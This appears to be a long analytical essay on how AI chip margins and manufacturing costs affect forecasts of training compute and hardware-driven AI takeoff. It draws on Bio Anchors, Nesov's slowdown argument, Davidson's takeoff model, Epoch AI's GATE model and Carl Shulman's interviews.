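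A sudden price cut would be bad for a developer that had just bought its chips. If the price of new hardware halved within a year, on top of the usual improvement, the old hardware would lose 64% of its value that year instead of 28%. By this accounting, the developer's training runs would cost more than twice as much. Only runs on hardware bought after the cut would be cheaper.

Google had never sold its TPUs, so they had no market price. Cottier and colleagues made two estimates for each TPU and took the geometric mean. The lower estimate was a manufacturing cost, which they scaled from the H100's according to the TPU's speed and release date. The higher one was what a GPU of similar performance would have sold for. For the TPU v4, the estimates were $2,203 and $12,119, with a geometric mean of about $5,200. The researchers considered the lower estimate too low because it left out research,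 Google's smaller production volumes and the expense of designing the chip with Broadcom.

The published trend therefore mixes market prices with prices roughly halfway between market price and manufacturing cost. Without the models trained on TPUs, training costs grew by a factor of about 3 a year instead of 2.4. At that faster rate, they would rise from GPT-4's $40 million to $2.6 billion by the start of 2027. Some of the difference may come from which models remain in the sample, since removing the TPU-trained ones leaves only 22. Still, pricing some chips near cost and others at market prices can change the estimated growth rate even if no seller changes its markup.

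Hardware prices also affect only part of the cost of developing a model. For four models, including GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total. Selling whole racks at cost would cut the computing costs of these models by 48%, but their total cost by only 24% to 34%.

Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, forecast when someone could afford to train an AI about as capable as a person. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra projected three trends: the price of computing, developers' willingness to spend, and the efficiency of training algorithms. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that the price would then halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy 1.32 times as much each year. Spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached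 1% of GDP.

Cotra also capped price-performance at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, a guess about how far technology could eventually go. The cap is several hundred thousand times what a dollar would buy today if racks sold at cost, and prices would reach it around 2078 at the assumed pace. The model has no separate term for sellers' margins. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's price assumptions with experienced forecasters' predictions of the lowest price at which a widely used processor would sell. That is also a market price, which includes the seller's margin.

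Cotra's starting price is less pessimistic than a comparison with Epoch AI's estimate suggests. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives Epoch AI's estimate of the best price-performance of a GPU as 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, ten times Cotra's figure for 2025. An H100 bought for $30,000 would deliver about that much if it ran at full speed for four years and servers, buildings and electricity were free. At 40% utilisation and $1.40 an hour, an H100 delivers about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, two and a half times Cotra's figure. Most of the tenfold gap therefore comes from which costs the estimates include and the utilisation they assume.

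Cotra's forecast was most wrong about how fast algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the forecast with later data and finds it close on spending and on the growth of FLOP per dollar. But Cotra expected better algorithms to make each FLOP about 1.3 times as useful every year, and the measured rate was 3.0. After five years, that difference has the same effect as making computing 65 times cheaper, far more than cutting chipmakers' margins could achieve.

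*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a later forecast, uses prices in much the same way. It collected data on 500 systems, using reported costs where available and otherwise estimating them from public chip prices with a method adapted from Cottier and colleagues. From 2019 to 2025, the leading systems' performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and their hardware cost by a factor of 1.9, so price-performance improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year, the same rate Cotra assumed.

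If these trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips and cost $200 billion, not counting its buildings. If that cost is divided as it is in a GB300 system, the hardware would cost about $120 billion with the accelerators sold at cost, or $75 billion with the whole racks sold at cost. With costs growing 1.9 times a year, the leading system would then reach $200 billion nine months later in the first case and eighteen months later in the second. Pilz and colleagues think most of their cost estimates are within a factor of three of the truth, so the uncertainty in today's costs is as large as the effect of removing the margin.

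Neither price cut would change the 9 gigawatts of power the system needs. Pilz and colleagues expect power to limit growth more than chips or money will.

### The argument over a slowdown after 2028

A one-time saving matters most when spending stops growing, because compute can then increase only through better price-performance. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) projects what would happen in that case, assuming that AI has not become profitable enough by then to justify ever larger budgets.

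Nesov started from the systems that trained leading models. The system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had about 24,000 A100s. In 2026, a site in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips and be about 160 times as fast, a growth rate of 3.55 times a year. Much of that growth came from higher spending. Nesov estimated that a complete system cost $45,000 per H100 and $55,000 per GB200, which does two and a half times as much work. Price-performance therefore improved by only 1.42 times a year.

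If spending kept growing at the recent pace, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach without a major advance in AI's abilities. From 2022 to 2028, training systems would become about 2,000 times as fast. If the budget then stayed fixed and price-performance grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

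A commenter called romeo, who worked on the compute forecast for the AI scenario *AI 2027*, approached the same question from the supply side:

training compute = FLOP/s per mm² of chip × mm² produced worldwide × share used in the run × training time

Over the next three years, romeo expected the first three factors to grow by factors of 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 a year. Together, they would make compute grow 3.3 times a year, close to Nesov's 3.55. After that, no developer could keep increasing its share of the world's chips. With production growing 1.3 times a year and efficiency 1.2 times, compute would grow 1.56 times a year, somewhat faster than Nesov's 1.4.

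Romeo suspected that the difference came from profit margins. Nesov's calculation extrapolates market prices, whereas counting square millimetres of chip leaves prices out. If demand weakened while factories kept producing, chipmakers would have to accept lower margins, and the same budget would buy more chips. Romeo also saw a weakness in this explanation, since margins can only fall once.

Compute grows about 11% a year faster in romeo's forecast than in Nesov's. Falling margins could supply that extra growth for only part of the 22 years that Nesov's projection covers. They could supply it for about eight and a half years if computing became 2.5 times cheaper overall, or for about six years if it became 1.9 times cheaper, as it would if whole racks were sold at cost.

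Nesov replied that avoidable chip margins were at most about 60% of a system's cost, based on a calculation of 62% for H100s. Removing them would save 2.8 of the 22.5 years. If the margins disappeared quickly, the extra growth would come before 2030 and make the later slowdown even sharper.

The two forecasts ended up close together mainly because Nesov let spending grow. The largest technology companies spend three or four times as much on capital projects today as the largest spenders did in the dot-com boom around 2000, after adjusting for inflation. If AI companies' budgets grew similarly, Nesov thought, the second 2,000-fold increase could come in 2045 instead of 2050. The commenter agreed and restated both forecasts for 2028 to 2045:

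| Approach | First factor | Second factor | Growth in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nesov | Spending, 1.1 a year | Price-performance, 1.4 a year | About 1.55 a year |
| romeo | Chip production, 1.3 a year | Efficiency, 1.2 a year | About 1.55 a year |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both writers called their numbers rough and changed some of them during the discussion. Nesov also expected spending to fall sharply in the early 2030s and then recover, which a steady 1.1 does not reflect.

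In a later comment, romeo put Nvidia's margin back into the price trend, expecting a fourfold gain in price-performance as the margin gradually shrank by 2045. Spread over 20 years, that adds about 7% a year. With manufacturing costs falling 5% a year and FLOP/s per square millimetre growing 25%, price-performance would grow roughly 1.4 times a year, compared with 1.31 times without the shrinking margin. Nesov objected that Nvidia's margin was only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, so removing all of it would let a dollar buy only about 1.33 times as much computing.

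Recent price data could lead a forecaster to count the same saving twice. The performance per dollar of Nvidia's chips rose by a factor of 2.7 between 2023 and late 2025, but the fall in markup alone accounts for a factor of 2.26. Everything else improved it by 7% a year. Anyone who extrapolates this trend and then adds a gain from lower margins has to explain how the margin can fall that far twice. The longer record is more encouraging, because performance per dollar has improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year since 2016 even though Nvidia's company-wide margin rose.

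So far, spending has not slowed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic's computing budget is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. At Anthropic's pace, halving the price of computing would add only as much computing as six months of budget growth. The cloud companies that build much of the capacity may be closer to a limit. In June, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, capital spending at five of them was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. To keep building at that rate, they would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings, which they could do for a while.

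### How many years does a price cut save?

Nesov's 2.8 years come from a formula that works for any target. Let C be the compute a developer can afford now and g the factor by which it grows each year. After t years, the developer can afford C × gᵗ. To reach a target X, it needs

t = ln(X / C) / ln(g)

If computing suddenly becomes k times cheaper, the developer starts from k × C instead, and subtracting the new waiting time from the old one gives

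time saved = ln(k) / ln(g)

The price cut saves the same amount of time whatever the target, whether it is 10 times or 2,000 times today's compute. Halving the price saves one doubling time.

In the table, k = 1.9 corresponds to whole racks selling at cost and k = 2.5 to Nesov's upper limit. The last column shows the result of applying the chip's markup, about five, to the entire cost of computing.

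| Yearly growth, g | What is growing | k = 1.9 | k = 2.5 | k = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | Compute with flat spending | 1.9 years | 2.7 years | 4.8 years |
| 1.49 | Compute with flat spending, at recent price-performance growth | 1.6 years | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |
| 3.55 | Leading training systems, with spending growing | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 13 | Benchmark results per dollar | 3 months | 4 months | 8 months |

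The faster compute is already growing, the less time a price cut saves. Cheap chips could therefore bring a given training run forward by a couple of years in a stagnant market, but only by months during a boom.

Bio Anchors, whose original forecast centred on the 2050s, falls in between. With Cotra's assumptions for price, spending and algorithms, compute adjusted for better algorithms grows about 2.6 times a year after 2025. Selling racks at cost would bring the forecast forward by about eight months, and even k = 5 would do so by only 20 months.

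The 13-fold rate comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which tracked the lowest cost for an AI to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could do it for 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall and much faster than the average. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the average fall at 47% a quarter.

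This rate measures the cost of using a finished model, and only for a level of performance that some model has already reached. It also includes improvements unrelated to chips. For example, a developer can reach last year's score with a smaller model, which needs fewer FLOP per answer. Roodman and Bye estimate that these costs are falling about six times as fast as the price of compute. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as many FLOP each year, other improvements have to supply the remaining factor of almost nine.

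The rate also varies a lot with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and cites earlier work that found a factor of 24.5 for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2 for another. At a factor of 5 a year, k = 2.5 is equivalent to seven months of progress instead of four. None of these rates can replace g in a forecast of training FLOP, because a developer training a larger model than anyone has trained before can't save money by substituting a smaller one.

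The growth of compute, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, is a better rate to use for the cost of training a model of fixed ability. Astral Codex Ten puts this growth at 10.7 times a year, with compute growing 3.6 times and algorithms becoming 3.0 times as efficient. At that rate, k = 2.5 saves four to five months.

All of these savings assume that a developer can buy k times as many chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and gives four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion data centre, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. If computing became 2.5 times cheaper tomorrow, the calculated saving in a boom would be nine months, but building the factories and data centres for the additional chips could take longer.

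### Do margins pay for later gains?

The formula also assumes that g stays the same after the price cut. But if chipmakers use their margins to pay for research, lower margins could slow the improvement of later chips. A developer would then benefit at first but might eventually be worse off than without the cut.

The writer Benjamin Todd raised a similar problem in a comment on Nesov's post. He argued that hardware has kept improving because the industry kept spending more on research. If spending on chips stopped growing, research budgets would stop growing too, and improvement might drop to almost nothing. Nesov replied that the price trend had continued for decades even though nobody could predict what would sustain it next, but agreed that an end to it would make the slowdown worse. Todd acknowledged that sales of phones and other devices might keep funding research into smaller transistors.

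Todd's argument concerns flat spending, but it can also be tested on lower margins. If a price cut gives an initial k-fold advantage, but annual growth then falls from a factor of g to a factor of h, the advantage is used up after ln(k) / ln(g / h) years.

| Growth after the cut (previously 1.40) | Advantage lasts, k = 1.9 | Advantage lasts, k = 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.35 | 18 years | 25 years |
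| 1.31 | 10 years | 14 years |
| 1.27 | 7 years | 9 years |
| 1.00 | 2 years | 3 years |

The third row is close to what would happen if Nvidia's designers stopped making progress. In romeo's estimate, smaller transistors have improved FLOP/s per square millimetre by about 1.25 times a year and Nvidia's designs by only 1.1. Without the design gains, improvement of 1.4 times a year would fall to 1.27 (1.4 divided by 1.1). Even in this extreme case, buyers would be ahead for at least seven years, though by 2045 they would have less compute than if they had kept paying the margin.

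Nvidia's current spending on research and overheads takes up little of its margin. If it cut its prices to cover only that spending and the cost of manufacturing, buyers would get nine-tenths of the saving they would get if accelerators were sold at manufacturing cost.

Todd's point that research has to keep growing is harder to answer. Suppose Nvidia must increase its operating expenses by 25% a year to keep improving its chips, while customers' total spending on its products stays flat. At today's prices, Nvidia has $75 of every $100 in revenue left after its cost of sales and spends $8 on operating expenses, so it could do this for ten years before making a loss. If it cut its prices by two-thirds, customers would get three times as many products for the same money, and Nvidia would have $25 of every $100 left. It could then keep increasing its expenses for five years. Lower margins would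 therefore shorten the period in which research budgets could grow, but wouldn't end it immediately.

This calculation assumes Nvidia could spend its whole profit on research, which shareholders may not allow. It also leaves out research by Nvidia's rivals. If Nvidia's margin shrinks because Google and Amazon are selling more chips, those companies will be paying for chip research too. They would repeat some of Nvidia's work, so a dollar of research might achieve less, but progress would depend less on any one company's profits.

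Cutting the margins of TSMC and ASML would be riskier for long-run growth, because their research makes smaller transistors possible. Buyers would also gain less, since halving what foundries, memory makers and chip-equipment makers charge would together make a data centre only about 5% cheaper. If these price cuts slowed the growth of price-performance from 1.40 to 1.38 times a year, buyers would lose the whole benefit in under four years.

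## How does the floor enter models of hardware-driven takeoff?

If AI systems took over most chip research from people, and better chips led to better AI, hardware could improve much faster than past trends suggest. Researchers call a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement a takeoff, or an intelligence explosion if it is very fast. Cheaper chips would probably bring a takeoff closer, but only if money limits the supply of computing. If factory capacity limits it, a lower price mostly changes who gets the money.

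### Better chips and more chips

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes two feedback loops in hardware. In one, AI takes over the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The same number of factories then produces faster chips, which train and run better AI, and that AI designs still faster chips. In the other, robots controlled by AI mine the raw materials, build chip factories and operate them. The extra chips produce more and better AI, which designs better robots to build more factories.

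| | AI designs better chips | AI and robots build more chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main delays | Months to bring a new technology into factories, and many months to print the chips | Years to build factories |
| Room for growth | About a millionfold | About 100,000-fold on Earth |
| Chance that this loop alone would make progress accelerate | About 65% | About 80% |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough. The delays also vary within each loop. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design right away, but someone has to build and install a new ASML machine before it can print anything. Of the millionfold improvement in chips, only about a hundredfold is available with the current kind of technology. The rest would require chips that approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physics allows for erasing one bit. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would let chip production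 grow another billionfold.

A third loop, in which AI improves software, would probably start earlier, because new software can run on chips that are already in service.

For a loop to accelerate, doubling its inputs has to more than double its output. Forethought estimates that each doubling of hardware research has historically produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. This figure depends on prices, so changes in sellers' margins can distort it. Between 2023 and late 2025, the performance per dollar of Nvidia's chips rose 2.7-fold, or 1.4 doublings. Without the fall in markup, the gain would have been only a quarter of a doubling. If research had doubled over the same period, only the 1.4 figure would suggest accelerating progress.

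Changes in markups distort estimates less when the record is longer. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the independent researcher Carl Shulman described a period in which computing per dollar rose a millionfold while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Computing per dollar therefore doubled 20 times while research effort doubled 4.2 times, a ratio of 4.8. Even if a fivefold fall in markups produced part of that gain, removing that part would still leave a ratio of 4.2.

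### A price inside Davidson's model

Forethought's limits on growth are physical, so chip prices don't affect them. Prices do affect the model that Tom Davidson published in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. The model measures progress by the "effective compute" in the largest training run:

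effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means how much a FLOP achieves compared with a FLOP in 2020. Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add:

growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of spending

Davidson's best guess is that training an AI able to do all cognitive work would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do 20% of it. In a simple version of the model without automation, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude (factor of ten) a year, so it crosses this gap of four orders of magnitude in eight years.

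The full model adds the feedback loops. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it combines capital, labour and effective compute to produce goods and services, hardware research and software research. As AI learns more tasks, effective compute does more of the hardware research. This makes FLOP per dollar rise faster, so developers can afford more effective compute in the next period. With Davidson's best guesses, takeoff lasts about five years. Across thousands of combinations of assumptions, the median is about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

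A lower markup raises FLOP per dollar only once. If whole racks sold at cost, a dollar would buy 1.9 times as much computing, which is 0.28 orders of magnitude, or 7% of Davidson's gap. In the eight-year version, this would shorten takeoff by about seven months if the price fell during takeoff. If the price fell beforehand, both milestones would arrive about seven months earlier, and the time between them would stay the same.

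The model does not represent companies' incentives to make a profit, so it cannot predict what chipmakers would charge during a takeoff.

Its most important input, the size of the gap, is also the weakest. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report objects to estimating the gap from how AI skill improves with compute within a single task, such as Go. The gap depends on how much harder the hardest paid work is than the easiest, and the reviewer thinks it could exceed eight orders of magnitude. In that case, selling racks at cost would cover less than 4% of those orders of magnitude.

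If another of the reviewer's objections is right, cheap hardware is more valuable than Davidson's model implies. Davidson multiplies hardware by software, so a better algorithm gives the same proportional gain at any scale. The reviewer cites measurements of neural networks trained on speech, in which the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with the amount of compute. The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer grows as the 1.18th power of the transformer's compute. By that measure, a 1.9-fold increase in a transformer's compute is equivalent to a 2.1-fold increase in an LSTM's. After three more advances of the same kind, a 1.9-fold increase would be worth as much as a 2.9-fold increase is today.

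The reviewer also points out that growth cannot keep accelerating without limit unless the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero. Davidson lists deployment delays among the things the model leaves out. This objection is especially strong for the hardware loops, where deployment involves building things and takes months or years.

### GATE's five orders of magnitude

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how investment in AI, automation and economic growth affect one another. Its equation for hardware research belongs to the same family of economic growth models as Davidson's:

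growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

H is the computing that a dollar of hardware provides per year, R is annual spending on hardware research, and θ is a constant that makes the equation match recent progress. At the default λ of 0.14, doubling research spending speeds up progress by 10%. At the default φ of 0.077, each doubling of H slows progress by 5% because the easier improvements are gone. To keep H growing at its initial 27.5% a year, research spending would have to grow by about 15% a year.

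Another equation turns spending into computing capacity:

yearly change in capacity = spending on new hardware × H − 30% of existing capacity

The 30% accounts for hardware that wears out or becomes obsolete. A higher H applies only to new purchases, whereas better software improves the whole stock.

GATE's starting value for H is 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar, based on an H100 that costs $40,000 and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The ceiling is 10²³, and progress slows as H approaches it. At 10¹⁹, with four of the five orders of magnitude left, progress is a fifth slower than it would be without the ceiling. The table compares the starting value with figures for newer chips, priced in several ways and rated at their dense 16-bit peak speeds.

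| Hardware | Cost per accelerator | FLOP per year per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 at GATE's price | $40,000 | 0.8 × 10¹⁸, rounded to 10¹⁸ |
| B200 at market price | $35,000 | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| B200 at manufacturing cost | $6,400 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| GB300, installed in a data centre | $92,100 | 0.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| GB300, installed, with the rack sold at cost | $51,600 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

A B200 priced at manufacturing cost provides about ten times as much compute per dollar as GATE's starting value. Removing the margin accounts for roughly a factor of 5, and using a newer chip for roughly a factor of 2. This puts the B200 at the top of GATE's range for the starting value, 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹.

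The last two rows are more realistic because they include the rest of the system. They also suggest that GATE's starting value is about right for a complete system in 2026, even though it comes from the price of an older chip alone. Selling the rack at cost raises H by a factor of 1.8, or a quarter of an order of magnitude. That equals about seven months of hardware and software progress at GATE's initial rates. The full tenfold increase would equal 28 months.

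A lower margin does not belong in the research equation. Suppose H jumped from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ during a simulation because Nvidia cut its prices. The equation would treat this as a tenfold technical improvement, and the growth of H would drop from 27.5% to about 18% a year, even though engineers had used up none of their ideas. A modeller could avoid this by splitting H into two parts:

H = computing per dollar of manufacturing cost / markup

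Research and physical limits would then affect only the top part, and competition only the bottom.

There is a good argument for starting GATE from the cost of making chips instead of their price. The model leaves out market structure and has an imaginary planner choose all investment to maximise the whole population's consumption. Nvidia's profit is not a loss to this planner, because its shareholders are part of the population. GATE also counts hardware research as a separate expense, starting at $100 billion a year, so a chip price that covers Nvidia's research counts some of that research twice.

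A modeller who replaces the price of a chip with its manufacturing cost also has to cut the initial spending, or the model will include chips that were never made. GATE starts with $200 billion a year of spending on compute, which buys 5 million chips at a price of $40,000 each. At a manufacturing cost of $6,400, the same spending would buy 31 million. If factories made only 5 million, the initial spending should be $32 billion a year.

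### Can an electricity price limit the price of hardware?

GATE's ceiling comes from an estimate of how efficient conventional chips could become, about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule in 4-bit arithmetic. Its authors assume that electricity could fall from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, so that a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10⁸ joules. Multiplying the two gives

5 × 10¹⁵ × 3.6 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar

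They then spread this over a ten-year life to get 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar.

One problem is that the starting value is in 16-bit operations, while the ceiling is in 4-bit operations. GATE's own figure for 16-bit arithmetic is about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, which lowers the ceiling to about 10²². With both values in 16-bit operations, the model has room for four orders of magnitude of improvement instead of five.

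A deeper problem is that the ceiling counts dollars spent on electricity, while the starting value counts dollars spent on chips. Applied to a B200, the same method gives a ceiling below what the chip already provides. A B200 does about 2.25 × 10¹² operations per joule, so with electricity at 10 cents, the method puts its ceiling at 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar. At manufacturing cost, it already provides 1.1 × 10¹⁹.

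The chip can exceed this "ceiling" because it costs $6,400 to make but would use about $8,800 of electricity in ten years of continuous operation. The price of electricity limits how much computing a dollar can buy when that dollar has to cover both the chip and its electricity, but it doesn't limit how cheap the chip can get. With electricity included, the B200 provides 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar at manufacturing cost, well below the ceiling, and 1.6 × 10¹⁸ at its market price. Removing the margin then triples H instead of multiplying it by 5.5.

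GATE raises a different doubt about this step. Chips might not be able to reach the best possible energy efficiency and the lowest possible energy price together, and something else could stop progress first. GATE allows for a ceiling anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, an uncertainty much larger than the effect of any margin.

Chipmakers' margins don't affect this ceiling, because it depends on energy. They also don't affect GATE's limit on the world's total computing, 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, which depends on how much heat computing on Earth could safely give off.

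### Counting factories instead of dollars

Suppose the world's factories can make 10 million B200s a year, and buyers spend $350 billion on them at $35,000 each. Nvidia then cuts the price to $6,400. A model that divides spending by price would now predict 55 million chips from the same budget, while a model limited by factory capacity would still predict 10 million. With output fixed at 10 million, the price cut transfers $286 billion from Nvidia to its buyers and adds no compute.

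In the second model, a margin is a transfer between companies, and it affects the supply of chips only through how the recipients use it. The recipients have more than enough money to expand. In 80,000 Hours' 2024 interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman puts TSMC's 2022 revenue at around $70 billion and the value of its plant and equipment at about $100 billion, or $1.43 of plant for each dollar of annual sales. The dies, memory and packaging in a B200, including those lost in failed packages, cost about $5,900. If memory makers need as much plant per dollar of sales as TSMC, each additional B200 of annual output requires about $8,400 of plant.

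Doubling output from 10 million to 20 million would therefore take around $84 billion, less than a third of Nvidia's gross profit on the original 10 million. New factories would cost more, because the $100 billion figure values TSMC's plant after years of depreciation. Nvidia's gross profit would cover them even at twice the price.

The effect of a lower margin depends on who would have spent the money on factories. Nvidia returns much of its profit to shareholders, but it also makes huge purchase commitments that give suppliers the confidence to build. Its customers might spend their savings on more chips, which would drive up the price of memory and wafers and pass the money to the companies that own the factories. In each case, the new chips would arrive years after the price cut.

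GATE allows for some of this. Although it counts dollars, its cost of new capacity rises steeply when capacity grows fast. If x is the amount of capacity added in a year as a share of what exists, then with GATE's default exponent of 4 and an assumed adjustment time of one year,

cost relative to slow expansion = ((1 + x)⁴ − 1) / 4x

Expanding capacity by 50% in a year doubles the cost of each unit, expanding it by 100% multiplies that cost by 3.75, and expanding it by 200% multiplies it by ten. If developers spend enough to double capacity in a year and hardware then becomes 1.9 times cheaper, the same money buys only 1.33 times as much new capacity, because most of the saving goes on the higher cost of expanding faster. With a tenfold price cut, it would buy only 2.5 times as much.

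In GATE, those higher costs come from using more real resources, for example through overtime and rushed construction. In an actual shortage, part of them would be extra profit for suppliers.

### A chip that pays for itself in weeks

The difference between money and factories matters most if AI becomes as capable as skilled workers. An installed GB300 costs its owner $92,100 up front, including its share of the building, or $51,600 if the rack sells at cost. Ignoring interest and upkeep other than electricity, which costs $0.13 an hour, the time it takes to earn this back is

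months = up-front cost / ((hourly rent − $0.13) × 730)

| Hourly rent | What it represents | Payback at market price | Payback with the rack at cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.31 | Full cost to a large owner in 2026 | 58 months | 32 months |
| $3.30 | Upper end of typical contracts in 2026 | 40 months | 22 months |
| $11.40 | $100,000 of work a year | 11 months | 6 months |
| $100 | A highly skilled worker's wage, around the clock | 38 days | 22 days |

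The last row follows Shulman's example, in which software as efficient as a brain lets an H100 do the work of a professional who earns $100 an hour. A $30,000 chip would earn back its price in 300 hours. The table gives longer times because it includes the cost of the rest of the system.

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that chips had "enormous markups" because demand had risen suddenly, and that their price also covered design costs. A year earlier, he had told Patel that the H100 had "a huge profit margin" that larger production could reduce. But his argument hardly depends on these margins. He said that if the best AI engineers could earn close to $10 million a year per chip, buyers could afford to pay ten times as much to get new factories built faster.

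A payback time of 38 days would not last long on the open market, because competition among buyers would push up the price. If buyers expected a GB300 to earn $100 an hour for its whole life, they could afford to pay about $3.6 million for the accelerator, almost 400 times what it costs to make. As the price rose towards that level, payback would again take years for new buyers, but it would still take only weeks for anyone who could get chips at manufacturing cost. That gap would give chipmakers a very strong reason to build factories.

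How long the gap lasted would depend on whether supply or demand grew faster. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* makes the same argument about the price of human-level AI in general.

Even if each chip earns back its cost in 38 days, the number of chips can't necessarily double that fast, because supply is limited. Suppose a company has a million chips that each earn $100 an hour. They bring in $876 billion a year, enough to buy 9.5 million installed GB300s at today's price. That is about twice the number of Blackwell chips shipped, according to the figure in Epoch AI's estimate of the B200's cost. Once the company had bought every chip on sale, it could only get more by taking them from other buyers.

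*GATE* cites an estimate that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. Shulman notes that some makers of complex products have expanded by 30% to 50% a year for many years. At those rates, output doubles every 1.7 to 2.6 years. Selling racks at cost would shorten payback by 16 days at $100 an hour, which is negligible compared with the two years it takes to build a factory.

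Shulman thinks companies could build factories much faster than they do now. He argues that TSMC and ASML expand cautiously because they could be left with empty factories and staff they no longer need. With demand this strong, that risk would mostly disappear. He considers the shortage of trained workers one of the biggest obstacles to rapid growth, but thinks AI could solve it by guiding unskilled people through each task with a phone and a headset. Robots would later replace those workers. Converted car factories might build the robots, much as American industry switched to making weapons in the Second World War.

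High profits have not yet had that effect on memory, which is still in short supply. This is only weak evidence against Shulman, because suppliers today worry about a glut and have to hire human engineers. But a factory also needs lithography machines from ASML, which needs parts from many specialised suppliers. Each would also have to expand, and a delay at any one could hold up the rest.

Shulman's forecast of demand has held up well. In 2023 he said that production of AI chips could grow more than tenfold if existing factories switched from making other products. Nvidia's revenue rose from around $25 billion a year at that time to an annual rate of over $460 billion by October 2026, although higher prices account for part of the increase. TSMC's most advanced factories are now full, so further growth depends much more on building new ones.

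### Would automated labour lower the floor?

AI could also reduce the manufacturing cost itself. The $6,400 cost of a B200 includes wages at every stage, from engineers at TSMC to workers at the companies that refine its chemicals. Shulman expects that removing the cost of human thinking, producing on a much larger scale and improving the technology could together cut the cost of machinery tenfold or more. He is mainly discussing robots, but the same changes would apply to chip factories.

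Rapid growth has the opposite effect. A company that uses a factory for ten years can spread its cost over ten years of output, but if industry is doubling every year, most of the return has to come from the first year. Shulman estimates that this raises capital costs about tenfold, and he thinks the two effects would roughly cancel out.

If the price of a B200, for example, had to repay $8,400 of new plant within a year, on top of today's parts prices, the chip would cost as much as $14,800 to make. That overstates the increase somewhat, because today's prices already cover some of the plant. Manufacturing cost could more than double during a takeoff, then fall far below today's level once growth slowed. A $14,800 chip earning $100 an hour would still pay for itself in under a week, so the higher floor would not stop anyone from building.

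Shulman also considers what would happen if chip technology stopped improving. Factories could then make the same design for many years, spreading the cost of research over so many chips that it would add almost nothing to the price of each. He estimates that cheaper production could lower the cost of computing by perhaps another factor of ten before energy became the limit. Current figures support this, since electricity is $0.13 of the $2.31 hourly cost of a GB300, and even free chips, racks and buildings would make computing only 18 times cheaper. Nearly all of Forethought's millionfold improvement would have to come from chips that use less energy per operation.

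A company or government that owned the whole supply chain could make a B200 for about $3,600, the estimate with TSMC's and the memory makers' profits removed, instead of paying $35,000. But as long as other people would pay $35,000, it would give up a sale at that price for each chip it kept. If its own use of a chip were worth only $20,000, it would do better to sell the chip and use the money for something else. Google faces this choice when it divides its TPUs between its own research and its cloud customers.

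If a government banned outside sales, the lost revenue would no longer matter, but chips would still be scarce. By using a chip for one project, the owner would still give up what it could have done for another. Its factories would make no more chips in the first year than they did under separate owners.

The owner could then expand faster. Its memory division wouldn't need a long contract before building a factory, because the owner would know its own future demand. The owner could also put all the profit from its AI into new factories, including the share that Nvidia now pays out to shareholders. It would still have to wait for the factories to be built, and if AI turned out to be less useful than it expected, it would lose much more money than any single supplier would.
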